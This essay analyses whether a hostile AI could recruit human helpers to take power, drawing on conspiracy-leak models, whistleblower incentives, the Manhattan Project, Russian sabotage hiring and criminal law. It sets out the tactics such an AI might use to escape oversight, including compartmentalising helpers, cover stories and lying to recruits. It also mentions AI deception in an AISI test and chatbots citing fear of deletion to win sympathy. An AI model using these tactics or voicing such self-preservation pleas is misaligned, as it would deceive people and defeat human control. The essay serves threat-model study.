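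Critics of the argument ask why a powerful AI would spend years making friends if it could win quickly by force. They also point out that people would have AI systems of their own. If one AI gained wealth and influence at its customers' expense, someone could train a competitor that didn't. But competitors would help only if they were trustworthy, and they might all be copies of a few similar models.

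*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* describes a hypothetical AI that sets out to build a mass movement. The AI understands people extremely well, but it can run only in one large data centre, and trying to seize power by force would probably get it shut down. It therefore tries to make as many people as possible want to keep it. It offers a religion to those who would like one. It presents the religion to more sceptical people as a metaphor for a prosperous partnership between humans and AI. It tells the most sophisticated people that it will win anyway, so they may as well join and help keep the others believing.

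In this scenario, the people at the top cooperate knowingly, but part of their job is to keep deceiving everyone below them. An AI that never misled anyone could still offer the partnership and make the threat, but it could not use most of the religion.

The essay calls the scenario very uncertain. AI would have to remain for a long time able to sway whole populations but unable to take over by other means, and one AI would have to be far ahead of the rest. The essay also supposes, without offering data, that 25 to 30% of the public readily adopt fanatical new beliefs. The personas of 2025 attracted a tiny fraction of that share, but they weren't working together. Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* reports that Lopez rejects the word "cult" for this reason.

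One reader suggested that developers could cheaply weaken such a movement by promising to preserve old models without keeping them running. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it had released for as long as the company exists. Such promises would satisfy many people who worry that retiring a model kills it, so an AI would have fewer sympathisers to recruit.

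### When the belief is false

A sincere believer can still be deceived. Suppose the woman leases the warehouse because her chatbot has told her that it suffers, that its developer will delete it on Friday, and that it only wants to be left in peace. She knows that she is working for an AI and defying its owner. But if the AI invented the suffering and is planning to take power, it got her help by lying, and her case is evidence that deception matters. If a man has read and agrees with the arguments for successionism, and helps after hearing an accurate account of the plan, his case is evidence against this, because an AI that never lied could have recruited him too.

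For cases in between, we can ask whether the person would still help if a given false statement were corrected. The woman might still lease the warehouse if she learned that the deletion was due next year rather than on Friday, in which case that lie only got the AI her help sooner. If she would stop helping on learning that the AI meant to rule over people, then the AI needed the lie about wanting peace to get her help.

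Most of the GPT-4o campaigners pass this test. They knew GPT-4o was a company's program, and they became attached to it by talking to it. Some may have been wrong about why its successors felt colder, since *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) concludes that the newer models were no less empathetic. But someone who misses the way GPT-4o talked would probably still miss it after reading the paper.

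The persona cases are harder to classify because there may have been no deceiver. Chatbots tend to agree with people, and a researcher in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* describes a feedback loop in which they reinforce a user's beliefs "no matter how outlandish". *Persona Parasitology* also makes the point that a persona that tells users they have awakened it will spread further than one that doesn't, whether or not anything intends this. So these users are weak evidence about an AI's skill at lying. But many of them would never have become involved if their chatbots had been trained not to make such claims, which suggests that false statements can recruit people even when no one planned it.

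Nobody knows how to check an AI's claim to be conscious. LaMDA told Lemoine that it was aware of its own existence and afraid of being turned off, but an honest AI in the same position might have to say that it didn't know whether it had feelings. That would move fewer people, but it might be enough for someone who thinks even a small chance of suffering justifies taking a risk to prevent it.

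## Why helpers who know are risky to rely on

A person who knows about an AI's plan can tell somebody else, whether she is helping for money or out of conviction. She might talk because she is frightened or has quarrelled with another helper, or because the police have offered her a better deal. She might also decide that the AI won't keep its promises.

### Counting the people who could talk

Suppose that *n* people know about a plan and that each has a chance *q* of reporting it before it succeeds. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is

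(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each of 50 helpers has an independent 2% chance of talking, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. The plan will probably leak even though each helper is 98% reliable. With five helpers, the chance of silence is 90%. Time matters as much as the number of helpers. If each of the 50 had a 2% chance of talking every year, the plan would have less than a 1% chance of staying secret for five years.

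This counts only the people who said yes. If one person in ten accepts, the AI has to approach 500 people to hire 50, and the other 450 have heard the plan and turned it down. If each of them has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that none does is 0.99⁴⁵⁰, or about 1%. The 50 helpers also have to keep quiet, and the chance that everyone does is about 0.4%.

Most of the AI's risk of exposure here comes from the people who refuse, even though each is assumed to be only half as likely to talk as a helper. That assumption understates the risk, because a helper who goes to the police, unlike someone who refused, has to admit her own part.

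The AI could improve its chances by choosing people more carefully. If half of those it approached said yes, only 50 people would refuse, and there would be a 61% chance that all of them kept quiet. The AI would need to know a lot about people before approaching them, which might be possible if it could read their messages.

### How long groups have kept secrets

The percentages above are invented. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate a real rate from known scandals, because he wanted to show that a hoax as large as a faked moon landing would have come out by now. In his model, each of *N* conspirators has a small chance *p* of leaking in any year, and a single leak ends the secret. The rate of exposure per year is

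*φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

and the chance that the secret has come out after *t* years is

*L* = 1 − exp(−*φt*)

where exp is the exponential function. To find *p*, he took three secrets that insiders had exposed and assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Secret | People counted | Years | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
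| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

At the lowest of these rates, a group can keep its risk of exposure under 5% for five years with up to about 2,500 members, or for ten years with up to 1,257. At the FBI rate, the same formula gives limits of 42 and 21 members.

At Grimes's rates, a plot with 50 helpers would have between a 0.1% and 6% chance of being exposed over five years, compared with 64% in the invented example. If those rates were right, an AI's own helpers would be unlikely to expose it, though the people who refused to help still might.

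But the leak rates are probably too low for this purpose. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that the model counts everybody who worked for an institution, though far fewer people could have exposed the secret. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 staff had known about the surveillance, the estimated leak rate would be a hundred times higher. Grimes deliberately overcounted to be generous to the conspirators. That is sensible for debunking huge hoaxes, but it makes small plots look much safer than they are.

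Another bias could instead make the estimated leak rate too high. All three secrets came out, and any rate based only on exposed secrets leaves out the groups that kept theirs, which nobody can list. Hagen thinks that, because of this and the other problems, the common belief that conspiracies tend to fail has little support. He also treats the Tuskegee study as proof that the model is wrong, because the researchers deceived their patients from its start in 1932, so the deception lasted 40 years rather than 25. But this doesn't quite disprove the model, since on Grimes's own figures a group of 6,700 would have about a one-in-three chance of keeping a secret for 40 years.

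The model also had a mathematical error. Its curves for groups that shrink as members die showed the chance of exposure rising and then falling, even though a secret that has come out cannot become secret again. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a reader's comment on the journal's website, pointed this out. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed the equations, and the results for groups of constant size stayed the same. The formula for *φ* still gives odd results for very large groups because *φ* can never exceed one leak a year, which implies that a secret known to everyone on Earth would have a 37% chance of surviving its first year.

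None of this gives an AI a reliable number. The most useful finding may be Grimes's remark that conspiracies probably stay secret mainly because few people are involved, not because those people are unusually discreet. He also says that only people who know enough about the deception should count towards *N*, the number of conspirators. Paying helpers who know about the deception would therefore not reduce *N*, but giving 45 of 50 helpers a convincing cover story would cut it to five.

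### When the sum misleads

People don't decide independently whether to talk. Suppose there is an even chance that the helpers all trust the AI and nobody reports it, and an even chance that something has shaken their trust and each has a 4% chance of reporting it. Each helper's overall chance of reporting it is still 2%, but the chance that nobody does rises from 36% to 56%. If their trust does fail, though, several may talk at about the same time, and the police are more likely to believe several people than one.

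A report may also have no effect. Hagen gives examples from the scandals in the table. Warnings about NSA surveillance had little effect before Edward Snowden's in 2013. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, said in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm. Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded in 1972. A group of Black professionals sent an editorial about the study to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, with no result.

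Someone who says that a computer offered him money to help it seize power might have even more trouble being taken seriously. If the authorities acted on only one report in ten, the plan with 50 helpers and 450 refusals would have a 58% chance of not being stopped, instead of 0.4%. But Hagen thinks Snowden succeeded where the others had failed because he had proof, and everyone an AI recruits by text message has a written copy of the offer.

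Some plans need to stay secret only briefly. If an AI needs a building's power cut on Friday night, a helper who confesses on Saturday harms it only by making the next helper harder to recruit.

A plan that nobody would try to stop doesn't need secrecy. For example, JURIST mentions a RentAHuman task to water a thirsty-looking tree, and it wouldn't matter if a thousand people turned that down and told others about it.

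### What others will pay for the secret

Some people report wrongdoing without being paid to, like the staff who resigned from AI companies in 2026 and published their reasons. Others need an incentive to take the risk, which governments have learned to provide.

American law lets a private person sue a company that is cheating the government and keep part of what the government recovers. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* puts recoveries from such cases between 1996 and 2005 at more than $9 billion. Since 2010, people who report financial fraud have also been able to claim 10 to 30% of the money collected in cases worth more than $1 million. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee found that this offer made corporate financial fraud 12 to 22% less likely, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* Critics say the agency running the programme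 often ignores its own rules.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) studied how frauds at large American companies came to light. Employees revealed 19% of them, auditors 14%, and the financial regulator, the SEC, 6%. Where informants could earn a reward, the money influenced who detected the fraud and didn't lead to more frivolous lawsuits. In the published version (2010), they say that money helps explain why employees come forward, while the hope of a better reputation is generally a weak motive. The study includes only frauds that somebody discovered, just as Grimes's three secrets were all discovered.

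Price-fixing cartels are closer to a plot with accomplices, because every member is guilty and could betray the rest. Since 1993, a cartel member has been able to avoid the US government's penalties by confessing and cooperating fully, but only if it confesses before the other members do. A member that would rather stay silent may therefore confess because it fears that another will confess first.

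Economists can't count undetected cartels, so they have to judge leniency policies indirectly. If leniency works, discoveries should jump when it starts, as members rush to confess, and then fall as companies form fewer cartels. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, tested a model of this kind on 20 years of American cases, and the results were consistent with leniency helping the government both detect and deter cartels. In laboratory experiments, where researchers can see every cartel, leniency usually reduces the number that form.

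The effect of the European Union's leniency programme is less clear, and in some experiments the cartels that formed despite leniency charged higher prices. But in the theoretical model in *The Impact of the Corporate Leniency Program on Cartel Formation* (Chen and Harrington, 2005), the most generous form of leniency always makes collusion harder.

In 2025 the US government began offering cash to individuals who report cartels. It paid the first award, $1 million, on 29 January 2026, to someone who had reported bid-rigging in online used-car auctions. National Law Review's *DOJ's Antitrust Division Makes First-Ever Whistleblower Award* (2026) reports that the auction company, EBLOCK, agreed to pay a $3.28 million fine, so the award was almost a third the size of the fine. An official described a "frenzy" of new reports since the programme began, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Pays First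 Whistleblower Award Under Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026). It is too early to know how many of these reports are true.

The same logic would apply to an AI's helpers. Suppose the bookkeeper with the warehouse expects another $4,000 if nobody talks, and will lose $60,000 if somebody else does. He could go to the police first in return for immunity, which would leave him with neither the gain nor the loss. If *x* is his estimate of the chance that somebody else will talk, then keeping quiet is worth

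4,000(1 − *x*) − 60,000*x*

This falls below zero once *x* passes 6.25%. If each of the other helpers has a 2% chance of talking, four of them are enough to make confession his better choice. In a group of 50, *x* is 63%. The others can do the same calculation, so 2% is no longer a realistic estimate of each one's chance of talking. An offer of immunity could break up a group like this even if nobody in it had a guilty conscience.

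The AI could reduce the danger by keeping its helpers apart, so that none of them knew how many others there were or could name them to the police. It could also pay them more. But if it has 50 helpers and the government offers $1 million to the first one who talks, the AI has to make silence worth more than $1 million to every helper, while the government has to pay only one.

A helper who doesn't know about the plan has nothing to sell. A well-publicised reward might still make him wonder about those forty computers.

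### The reporter who published the offer

Joe Tidy, who covers cybercrime for the BBC, describes in *'You'll never need to work again'* how criminals tried to recruit him in July 2025. A stranger on the messaging app Signal offered him 15% of a ransom if he gave a gang access to his work computer. The stranger claimed to recruit for Medusa, a group that breaks into organisations and demands money from them, and was open about what the access was for.

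Tidy asked a senior editor for advice and then played along. The recruiter raised the offer to 25%, said the ransom could reach tens of millions, and claimed that staff at two other organisations had already made similar deals. To show good faith, the gang offered a deposit of 0.5 bitcoin, then worth about $55,000.

This was far more than the Brazilian employee got for his login, which he sold for less than $1,000. But the gang didn't know what else Tidy had to gain. It apparently thought he was a technical employee with high-level access, when he was a reporter who could gain more by writing about the offer than by accepting it. Few people could use an offer that way, but most have something a recruiter can't see that could lead them to report it, such as a relative in the police or a boss they would like to impress.

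The gang also turned to trickery when its honest offer stalled. After three days, Tidy started delaying. His phone then filled with requests to approve a login to his BBC account, about one a minute. Criminals send these hoping the victim will press "accept" by mistake or to make them stop. Tidy called the BBC's security team, which cut off all his access as a precaution. The gang apologised, said the deal was still available, and deleted its Signal account a few days later.

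Publication doesn't seem to have hurt the gang much, because it had given no real name and could approach someone else the next day. An AI that can hide equally well might also survive many refusals. But if it runs on its developer's computers, a single published conversation could be enough for the developer to find it.

### Promises nobody can enforce

Tidy asked how he could be sure that the gang would pay him, and the recruiter replied, "Good question." An AI that recruits people openly will also have to explain how they can be sure it will pay them.

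Because an AI agent isn't a legal person, a worker it fails to pay can't sue it. As the JURIST commentary notes, she would first have to work out whether her contract was with the developer, the company that owned the account, or the website.

A company might solve part of this problem, since companies can own property, sign contracts and appear in court. The commentary cites a 1986 book by the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, who imagined a company that replaces its workers with machines, hands its decisions to computers and buys back all its own shares. He argued that nothing in company law would prevent this. An AI in control of such a company could make promises in the company's name, and an unpaid worker could sue the company.

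Whether the employer is a legal person hardly matters for illegal work, because courts don't enforce contracts to commit crimes. Someone who hides stolen computers for a human gangster can't sue him for her fee. Human criminals still manage to hire people, and an AI could copy their methods.

These methods work badly for a reward that is due after the AI has taken power. Suppose it promises a woman $10 million once it is in charge. If she thinks it has a 5% chance of winning, and a 10% chance of paying her if it wins, the promise is worth $50,000 to her. A promise of $10 billion wouldn't be worth a thousand times as much, because she would find it harder to believe.

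Someone who knowingly helps an AI has good reason to doubt that it would pay her, since by the time payment was due, no court could make it. In a Roman legend, Tarpeia opened the citadel to the besieging Sabines in return for what they wore on their left arms, meaning their gold bracelets. They crushed her to death with the shields they carried on the same arms.

On the other hand, an AI that ruled the world could give a helper a life-changing reward at almost no cost to itself, so even a slight preference for keeping its word might be enough to make it pay. But the helper can't check whether the AI has that preference.

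Paying in advance avoids the problem but moves the risk to the AI, because the helper can take the money and then do nothing or call the police. Paying in instalments divides the risk between them. The gang's deposit was a compromise of this kind, meant to guarantee Tidy a minimum payment.

Another solution is escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the work is done, as RentAHuman does for ordinary errands. For a crime, the AI would have to find somebody willing to hold the money, and that person might also learn about the crime. A program on a blockchain could replace that person and release cryptocurrency automatically, but only for results it can check, such as a computer coming online. Neither kind of escrow could guarantee a reward such as safety or high office under an AI government.

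A good reputation can also make promises believable. Suppose an employer would save *c* by cheating one worker, earns *g* from each later deal, and has a chance *d* of needing another deal after each one. If cheating would end all future deals, it pays to be honest when

*dg* / (1 − *d*) > *c*

With *c* at $1,000, *g* at $200 and *d* at 90%, the future deals are worth $1,800, so the employer pays. If *d* falls to 50%, they are worth only $200 and the employer cheats. An AI that depends on people for hundreds of errands therefore has a selfish reason to pay for each one. But a takeover might end its need for people, and *d* would then be close to zero. The woman could learn very little about what it would do then from its perfect record of paying couriers.

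### Whether an AI could trust people

Researchers have also been discussing the reverse problem of how people could buy an AI's cooperation. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes proposals to offer an untrustworthy AI money or computing power if it admits to misbehaving, reports other AIs or does honest work. The hope is that an AI with a poor chance of seizing power would prefer a smaller but guaranteed reward.

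In this case the AI has to confess before it is paid, and its developer could then retrain it and pay it nothing. It also has good reason to suspect a trick, because researchers regularly put AI systems in invented situations to see how they behave. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, told Transformer that developers have a particular incentive to trick their AIs into revealing bad intentions, so the AIs will be wary.

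The suggested remedies resemble what a human helper might ask for. Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton want AI companies to adopt honesty policies. Under such a policy, a company would mark its genuine offers as honest, never use that mark in a test, and compensate any AI it had deceived for a safety evaluation. Peter Salib, a law professor, thinks AIs should be able to own property and make contracts. Others have suggested a foundation whose trustees would hold money for an AI, so that the AI wouldn't have to trust the company that made the offer.

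In at least one small trial, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let the model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it didn't want to do, and offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. When offered a deal, it accepted more than 75% of the time, and they donated the $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than letting it take its objections to Fish did.

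People can make their promises believable more easily than a hostile AI can. They can openly set up a foundation or change the law years before anyone needs to rely on either, and they can keep many small promises in public. An AI that is hiding its aims can't do any of this in public. It could build a reputation for honesty about everything except its aims, but its helper would be relying on a kind of promise the AI had never had to keep before.

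### What lying costs

Deception also has risks, most obviously that people find out. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a model used fake accounts to pressure a real person to approve something harmful, and the person refused, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

A helper who discovers that an AI has deceived her may be more dangerous to it than a knowing helper who changes her mind. The knowing helper committed a crime and risks prison if she admits it, unless she gets immunity, while the deceived helper can usually say truthfully that she didn't know. The deceived helper may also be furious, and she is likely to have kept the AI's messages and payments.

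Even so, a good lie protects a secret much better than paying people well to keep it. Suppose the AI offers its 50 jobs with an innocent cover story. More people will accept, so it may have to approach only 100. If 2% of them see through the story and half of those report it, each of the 100 has a 1% chance of reporting the AI, and the chance that nobody does is 37%, compared with 0.4% when the AI tells the truth.

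If 10% see through the story, the chance of silence drops to 0.6%, hardly better than with the truth. At about 11%, lying loses its advantage. So lying would help with a plan like this only if the AI were good at it, in which case it could attempt plans that an honest AI could not. The risk of being found out also depends on the job. Someone who delivers a single parcel sees much less than someone who looks after a warehouse for two years, long enough to notice that the software firm has no customers.

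A deceived helper is also less useful than a knowing accomplice when something unexpected happens. If the developer's investigators ask to look inside the warehouse, a bookkeeper who thinks the software firm is real may let them in, because he doesn't know he has a reason to refuse.

Finally, lying makes an AI's promises harder to believe. Developers who have deceived AI systems in tests now have to think about how to convince those systems that an offer is real. An AI that had been caught lying to its couriers would have the same problem with an engineer whose help it wanted to buy, and it might have to pay her in full in advance.

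## Helpers who know only part of what they are doing

In most of the examples so far, the AI has either told a helper about its plan or made up a story. Ordinary employers seldom do either. They pay people and explain the job, but not the larger plan behind it. An AI could do the same, so a helper could be well paid and still know little about the AI's plan.

### The Manhattan Project

The largest well-documented case is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives a peak workforce of about 130,000, while the National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* counts more than 500,000 people over five years. Both figures can be right because many construction workers stayed only a few months. The project cost about $2 billion. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein 2013) puts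 this at a little under 1% of American spending on the war.

Very few of these people knew they were making a bomb. *Life* magazine guessed in August 1945 that a few dozen had understood the whole project and that perhaps a thousand more had known it involved atoms. That would be less than 1% of the peak workforce. According to Atomic Archive, many of the others learned what they had been working on when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio.

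General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each person to know only what their job required, a practice called compartmentalisation. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, thousands of operators, most of them young women, watched dials and turned knobs to keep the needles in the right place. They were separating uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Their supervisors taught them how to run the panels and told them, truthfully, that the work would help win the war.

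Groves therefore got a lot of unwitting help with little outright lying, although finding labour and supplies took some "subterfuge", according to Atomic Archive. In wartime, people accepted secrecy without further explanation, so a foreman could refuse to answer a question without anyone suspecting a crime. An AI hiring strangers couldn't count on the same acceptance unless it worked through a government or company they trusted.

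### What secrecy cost, and what leaked anyway

The operators' ignorance did not make them worse at running the control panels. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer in charge of Oak Ridge, arranged a production race between them and a team of physicists with doctorates. The operators won because the physicists kept stopping to investigate every small movement of the needles.

Work that needed thought was different. At the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, the physicist Richard Feynman took over a group of young soldiers who did calculations on punched-card machines. Nobody had told them what the numbers were for. Feynman got permission to explain, and in his account they began working nights and inventing better methods. They solved nine problems in three months, after solving three in the previous nine months. Their rate rose ninefold, but Feynman also credited a new way of running several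 problems at once, so knowing the purpose can't explain the whole increase.

Secrecy also made the work more dangerous. Staff at Oak Ridge were storing uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. Los Alamos sent Feynman to warn them, and he had to insist that they couldn't work safely without knowing what they were handling. Leo Szilard, one of the first physicists to propose the bomb, complained after the war that compartmentalization had kept researchers from putting together facts they already had. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, won an exception so that scientists there could discuss one another's problems.

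Despite all this, the project leaked. Its security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching people who weren't supposed to have it, and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. In March 1944 a Cleveland newspaper published an article about a "forbidden city" in New Mexico. An operator at Oak Ridge would have had little to give away, and the most serious leaks came from people who knew a lot. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, both physicists at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, mainly out of conviction.

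Groves hid the project's purpose mainly to keep it from Germany, the Soviet Union and Congress, rather than for fear that his workers would refuse. Almost all the scientists who knew about the bomb stayed. Joseph Rotblat is the only one known to have left for reasons of conscience, after he learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up trying to build one.

Still, knowing about the bomb did lead some people to object. In July 1945, 70 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed Szilard's petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first heard detailed surrender terms and rejected them. Groves held up the petition, and Truman did not see it before Hiroshima. The operators at Oak Ridge's control panels could not have signed a similar petition because they did not know they were helping to make a bomb.

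### Saboteurs hired online

Most Americans shared Groves's aim of winning the war. By contrast, since 2022 Russia has been hiring people across Europe from countries it regards as enemies. *More of the Same* (2026), a report by the think tank GLOBSEC and ICCT, a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, counts 151 incidents of arson, vandalism and other sabotage linked to Russia in four years. Of the 172 people involved on whom it has information, about 95% had no formal connection to Russian intelligence, and money was by far the most common motive. Russia denies the accusations.

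People who set fire to a building usually know what they are doing, but they are much less likely to know who wants it burned. A Dutch police official quoted by the Ukrainian site Hvylya said the offer is sometimes simply "Do you want to set fire to something for 5,000 euros?" ICCT found that many of the youngest recruits didn't know who the client was. Another 26 of the 172 people it studied held clearly pro-Kremlin views, and all but one of them knew they were working for Russian intelligence.

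People recruited by Russia often declare anti-Russian views but carry out the work anyway, according to Poland's internal security agency, quoted by TVP World. Recruiters sometimes lie to give people a different motive. ICCT reports that after one arson attempt failed, Russian handlers offered a reward in a white supremacist chat group and falsely said that people of colour lived in the house. Anyone who took the offer would have known they were going to burn a home, but would have been wrong about whose purpose the fire served.

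The best evidence of who knew what comes from English courts. *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025) concerns a fire in March 2024 at an East London warehouse that sent aid and satellite equipment to Ukraine. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, commissioned the fire through Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer who had joined its online channel. Earl knew the purpose, but Jake Reeves, who recruited for him, did not. The three men who carried out the attack knew only that they were going to burn a warehouse. The jury acquitted a fourth man, who drove them there, of knowing involvement.

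Two of these men later learned who the client was, and neither was deterred. Reeves began planning with Earl to attack the businesses of a Russian dissident in London. Nii Mensah, who had filmed the fire, was willing to consider similar work for money. Hiding the client from these two had apparently gained Wagner little, which supports the thesis that deception is unnecessary. But both had already agreed to commit arson, and Wagner wasn't threatening their own families.

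Their knowledge created another problem for Wagner. Reeves boasted to a friend about his contact with the group. Earl had already told Ashton Evans, who bought cocaine from him. Evans knew part of the warehouse's postcode three days before the fire and could have reported it, though he didn't.

A second case shows how little a paid arsonist may want to know. In May 2025 Roman Lavrynovych, aged 21, set fire to a car once owned by Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, and to the front doors of two houses, one of which Starmer owned. In the Central Criminal Court's *Sentencing Remarks R v Lavrynovych Ors* (2026), the judge says Lavrynovych took the jobs from a stranger saved in his phone as "EL Money" and never asked whose car it was or why EL wanted it burned. The judge doesn't say who EL worked for, so this may not be a Russian case.

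Lavrynovych brought along a helper, Petro Pochynok, who didn't know what the job was and wouldn't have come if he had. Pochynok found out when he saw the burning car. He filmed it for two seconds, put the phone down and ran away.

### What they earned and how often police caught them

*Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a paper by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that a recruit might be promised a few dollars to spray graffiti, $400 to put up a camera, or as much as $10,000 for crimes as serious as murder. Recruiters often offer Ukrainians about a tenth of what they offer people in western Europe. ICCT found that most of those who travelled abroad for a job received only a few hundred euros, while committed supporters of Russia often got several thousand, probably because they would attempt more difficult attacks.

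The Week's *The secret lives of Russian saboteurs* says that a recruiter promised Serhiy S., a man in Poland, $4,000 to burn down a suitable building in Wrocław. Recruiters often break such promises. Euronews (2025) reports that a Ukrainian teenager set fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius after agreeing to attack shopping centres for €10,000 and a BMW. RUSI says that he got a used vehicle but not the money, and The Insider's *Lithuania convicts 18-year old Ukrainian for IKEA arson ordered by Russian intelligence* says that the promised payment never came. Mensah said Reeves had offered him £20,000, but there is no evidence that he received it. Lavrynovych got nothing for the car but still agreed to burn the houses.

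An employer that doesn't expect to need a worker again has little reason to pay him. But Schuurman (2026), in *Mapping Russia’s covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, found that more than a third of 145 such agents had taken part in several operations. Presumably some employers do pay, or find people like Lavrynovych who keep working in the hope of being paid.

Nobody knows what share of these people get caught. The Associated Press found charges or convictions in about a quarter of the incidents it had linked to Russia, and many more had no publicly identified culprit. Germany recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 and rarely identified who was behind them, according to ICCT, though some may not have been sabotage. Lists of known agents don't show this share, because they leave out anyone who got away. Kevin Riehle, who studies Russian intelligence, argues in The Moscow Times'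 *Dismissing Russian Agents as ‘Disposable’ Misses How Espionage Works* (2026) that the attention to "disposable" agents distracts from recruits who remain undetected and are moving on to harder tasks.

The judge sentenced Mensah to nine years in custody and another year on licence. Even a 25% chance of that sentence would have made the work a very bad deal, because he would have been accepting an average of two and a quarter years in prison for £20,000, or less than £9,000 a year. He must either have thought the chance was much lower or not have worked it out.

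Few people accept such offers. In OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’*, an Estonian security expert described recruiting saboteurs through social media as "trash fishing", with a low success rate and very low costs. Poland's security agency, which reports 62 arrests in two years, says Russia is moving away from one-time recruits towards organised criminals and people with military or police experience (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits to professional sabotage cells* (2026)). Professional criminals presumably understand more of what they are doing, so the change suggests that ignorant amateurs are of limited use and that a hostile employer can find helpers who know more.

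### How criminal law grades knowledge

Courts have long had to decide how much to blame someone who knew only part of a crime. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes an old English case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but not his wife, because she hadn't known about the poison. She was an innocent agent, meaning someone who unknowingly carries out another person's crime. The law treats the poisoner as if he had given the child the apple himself.

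A helper can be guilty without knowing everything, but an English court held in *Johnson v Youden* (1950) that he must know the "essential matters" of the offence. In 1976 James Maxwell guided a carload of terrorists to a pub in Northern Ireland. He knew they were planning an attack but said he hadn't known it would be a bombing. The House of Lords upheld his conviction because bombing was one of the crimes he must have expected.

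Recklessness means knowingly taking a risk without a good reason. Lavrynovych claimed that EL had told him the houses were empty. The judge didn't believe him, and pointed out that the streets were obviously residential and that it was two or three in the morning. Lavrynovych hadn't meant to endanger anyone but hadn't cared whether he did, and he was sentenced to seven years.

A person is wilfully blind if they believe that a fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The US Supreme Court set these two conditions in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the idea from criminal law. In an earlier case, *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man agreed to drive a stranger's car from Mexico for $100. He noticed a hidden space in the boot and didn't look inside. It held 110 pounds of marijuana, and a federal appeals court upheld his conviction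 for knowingly importing it.

Under these rules, a bookkeeper who leases a warehouse for an AI and never suspects anything is an innocent agent. If he thinks the computers are probably part of a crime and tells his employer to stop copying him in on emails, he is wilfully blind. A bookkeeper who feels uneasy but doesn't ask falls between the two. He hasn't taken any deliberate step to avoid finding out, but a court might still find him reckless, if recklessness is enough for the offence.

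Helpers can also be punished for a purpose they knew nothing about. The judge in the warehouse case ruled that the terrorist purpose made the arson more serious even for the men who hadn't known about it, though their ignorance reduced the extra punishment. The judge gave the example of a burglar who steals a locked case for a fee, not knowing that it holds medicine for a gravely ill person. The burglar accepted that risk when he agreed to steal whatever was inside. A separate rule about crimes for foreign powers applies only if the offender knew or reasonably ought to have known about the foreign power.

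### When the employer is an AI

Krook asks how these rules would apply to people who take jobs from AI agents in five situations: an agent that commits a crime its user never wanted, a user who orders a crime, a user nobody can identify, a group of users, and a network of agents that give one another instructions. For each situation, he asks whether the user, the AI, its developer and the hired person would each be guilty. Of the 20 answers, one is a clear yes, nine are no, and ten depend on what somebody knew, intended or neglected.

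The count overstates the problem, since the AI itself accounts for five of the nine, and no court can currently convict an AI. The situations also aren't equally likely. But the law does have a gap. If an AI acts on its own and uses an unsuspecting courier, there is no person in Saunders's position to convict. If police can't identify the user, the courier may be the only person they can find, and Krook expects them to look hard for a reason to hold him responsible.

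The gap may be wider than Krook suggests. He relies on an English rule that made people guilty of a further crime if they had foreseen that a partner might commit it. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016), so foresight is now only evidence that someone intended to help with the further crime. The change would make it harder to convict a criminal user whose AI went further than the user had asked.

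Krook proposes holding users and hired workers strictly liable, without proof of a guilty mind, where the risks of AI agents are common knowledge. He would make it a crime to knowingly bypass an AI's safeguards, and he would hold developers liable for dangers to society as a whole and for poor safety practices across the company. He rejects punishing the AI, partly because it could copy itself or a user could open a new account. He also expects that courts may come to require reasonable care from workers, so that someone who accepted a huge, unexplained money transfer from an AI would be negligent.

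Strict liability seems harsh on a courier who had no reason to suspect anything. But it would encourage people to ask questions before taking a job, and a duty of reasonable care would do this more gently. Either rule would make silence less useful to a hostile AI, because the AI would more often have to answer questions. An AI that couldn't lie would then lose some helpers.

### People who prefer not to find out

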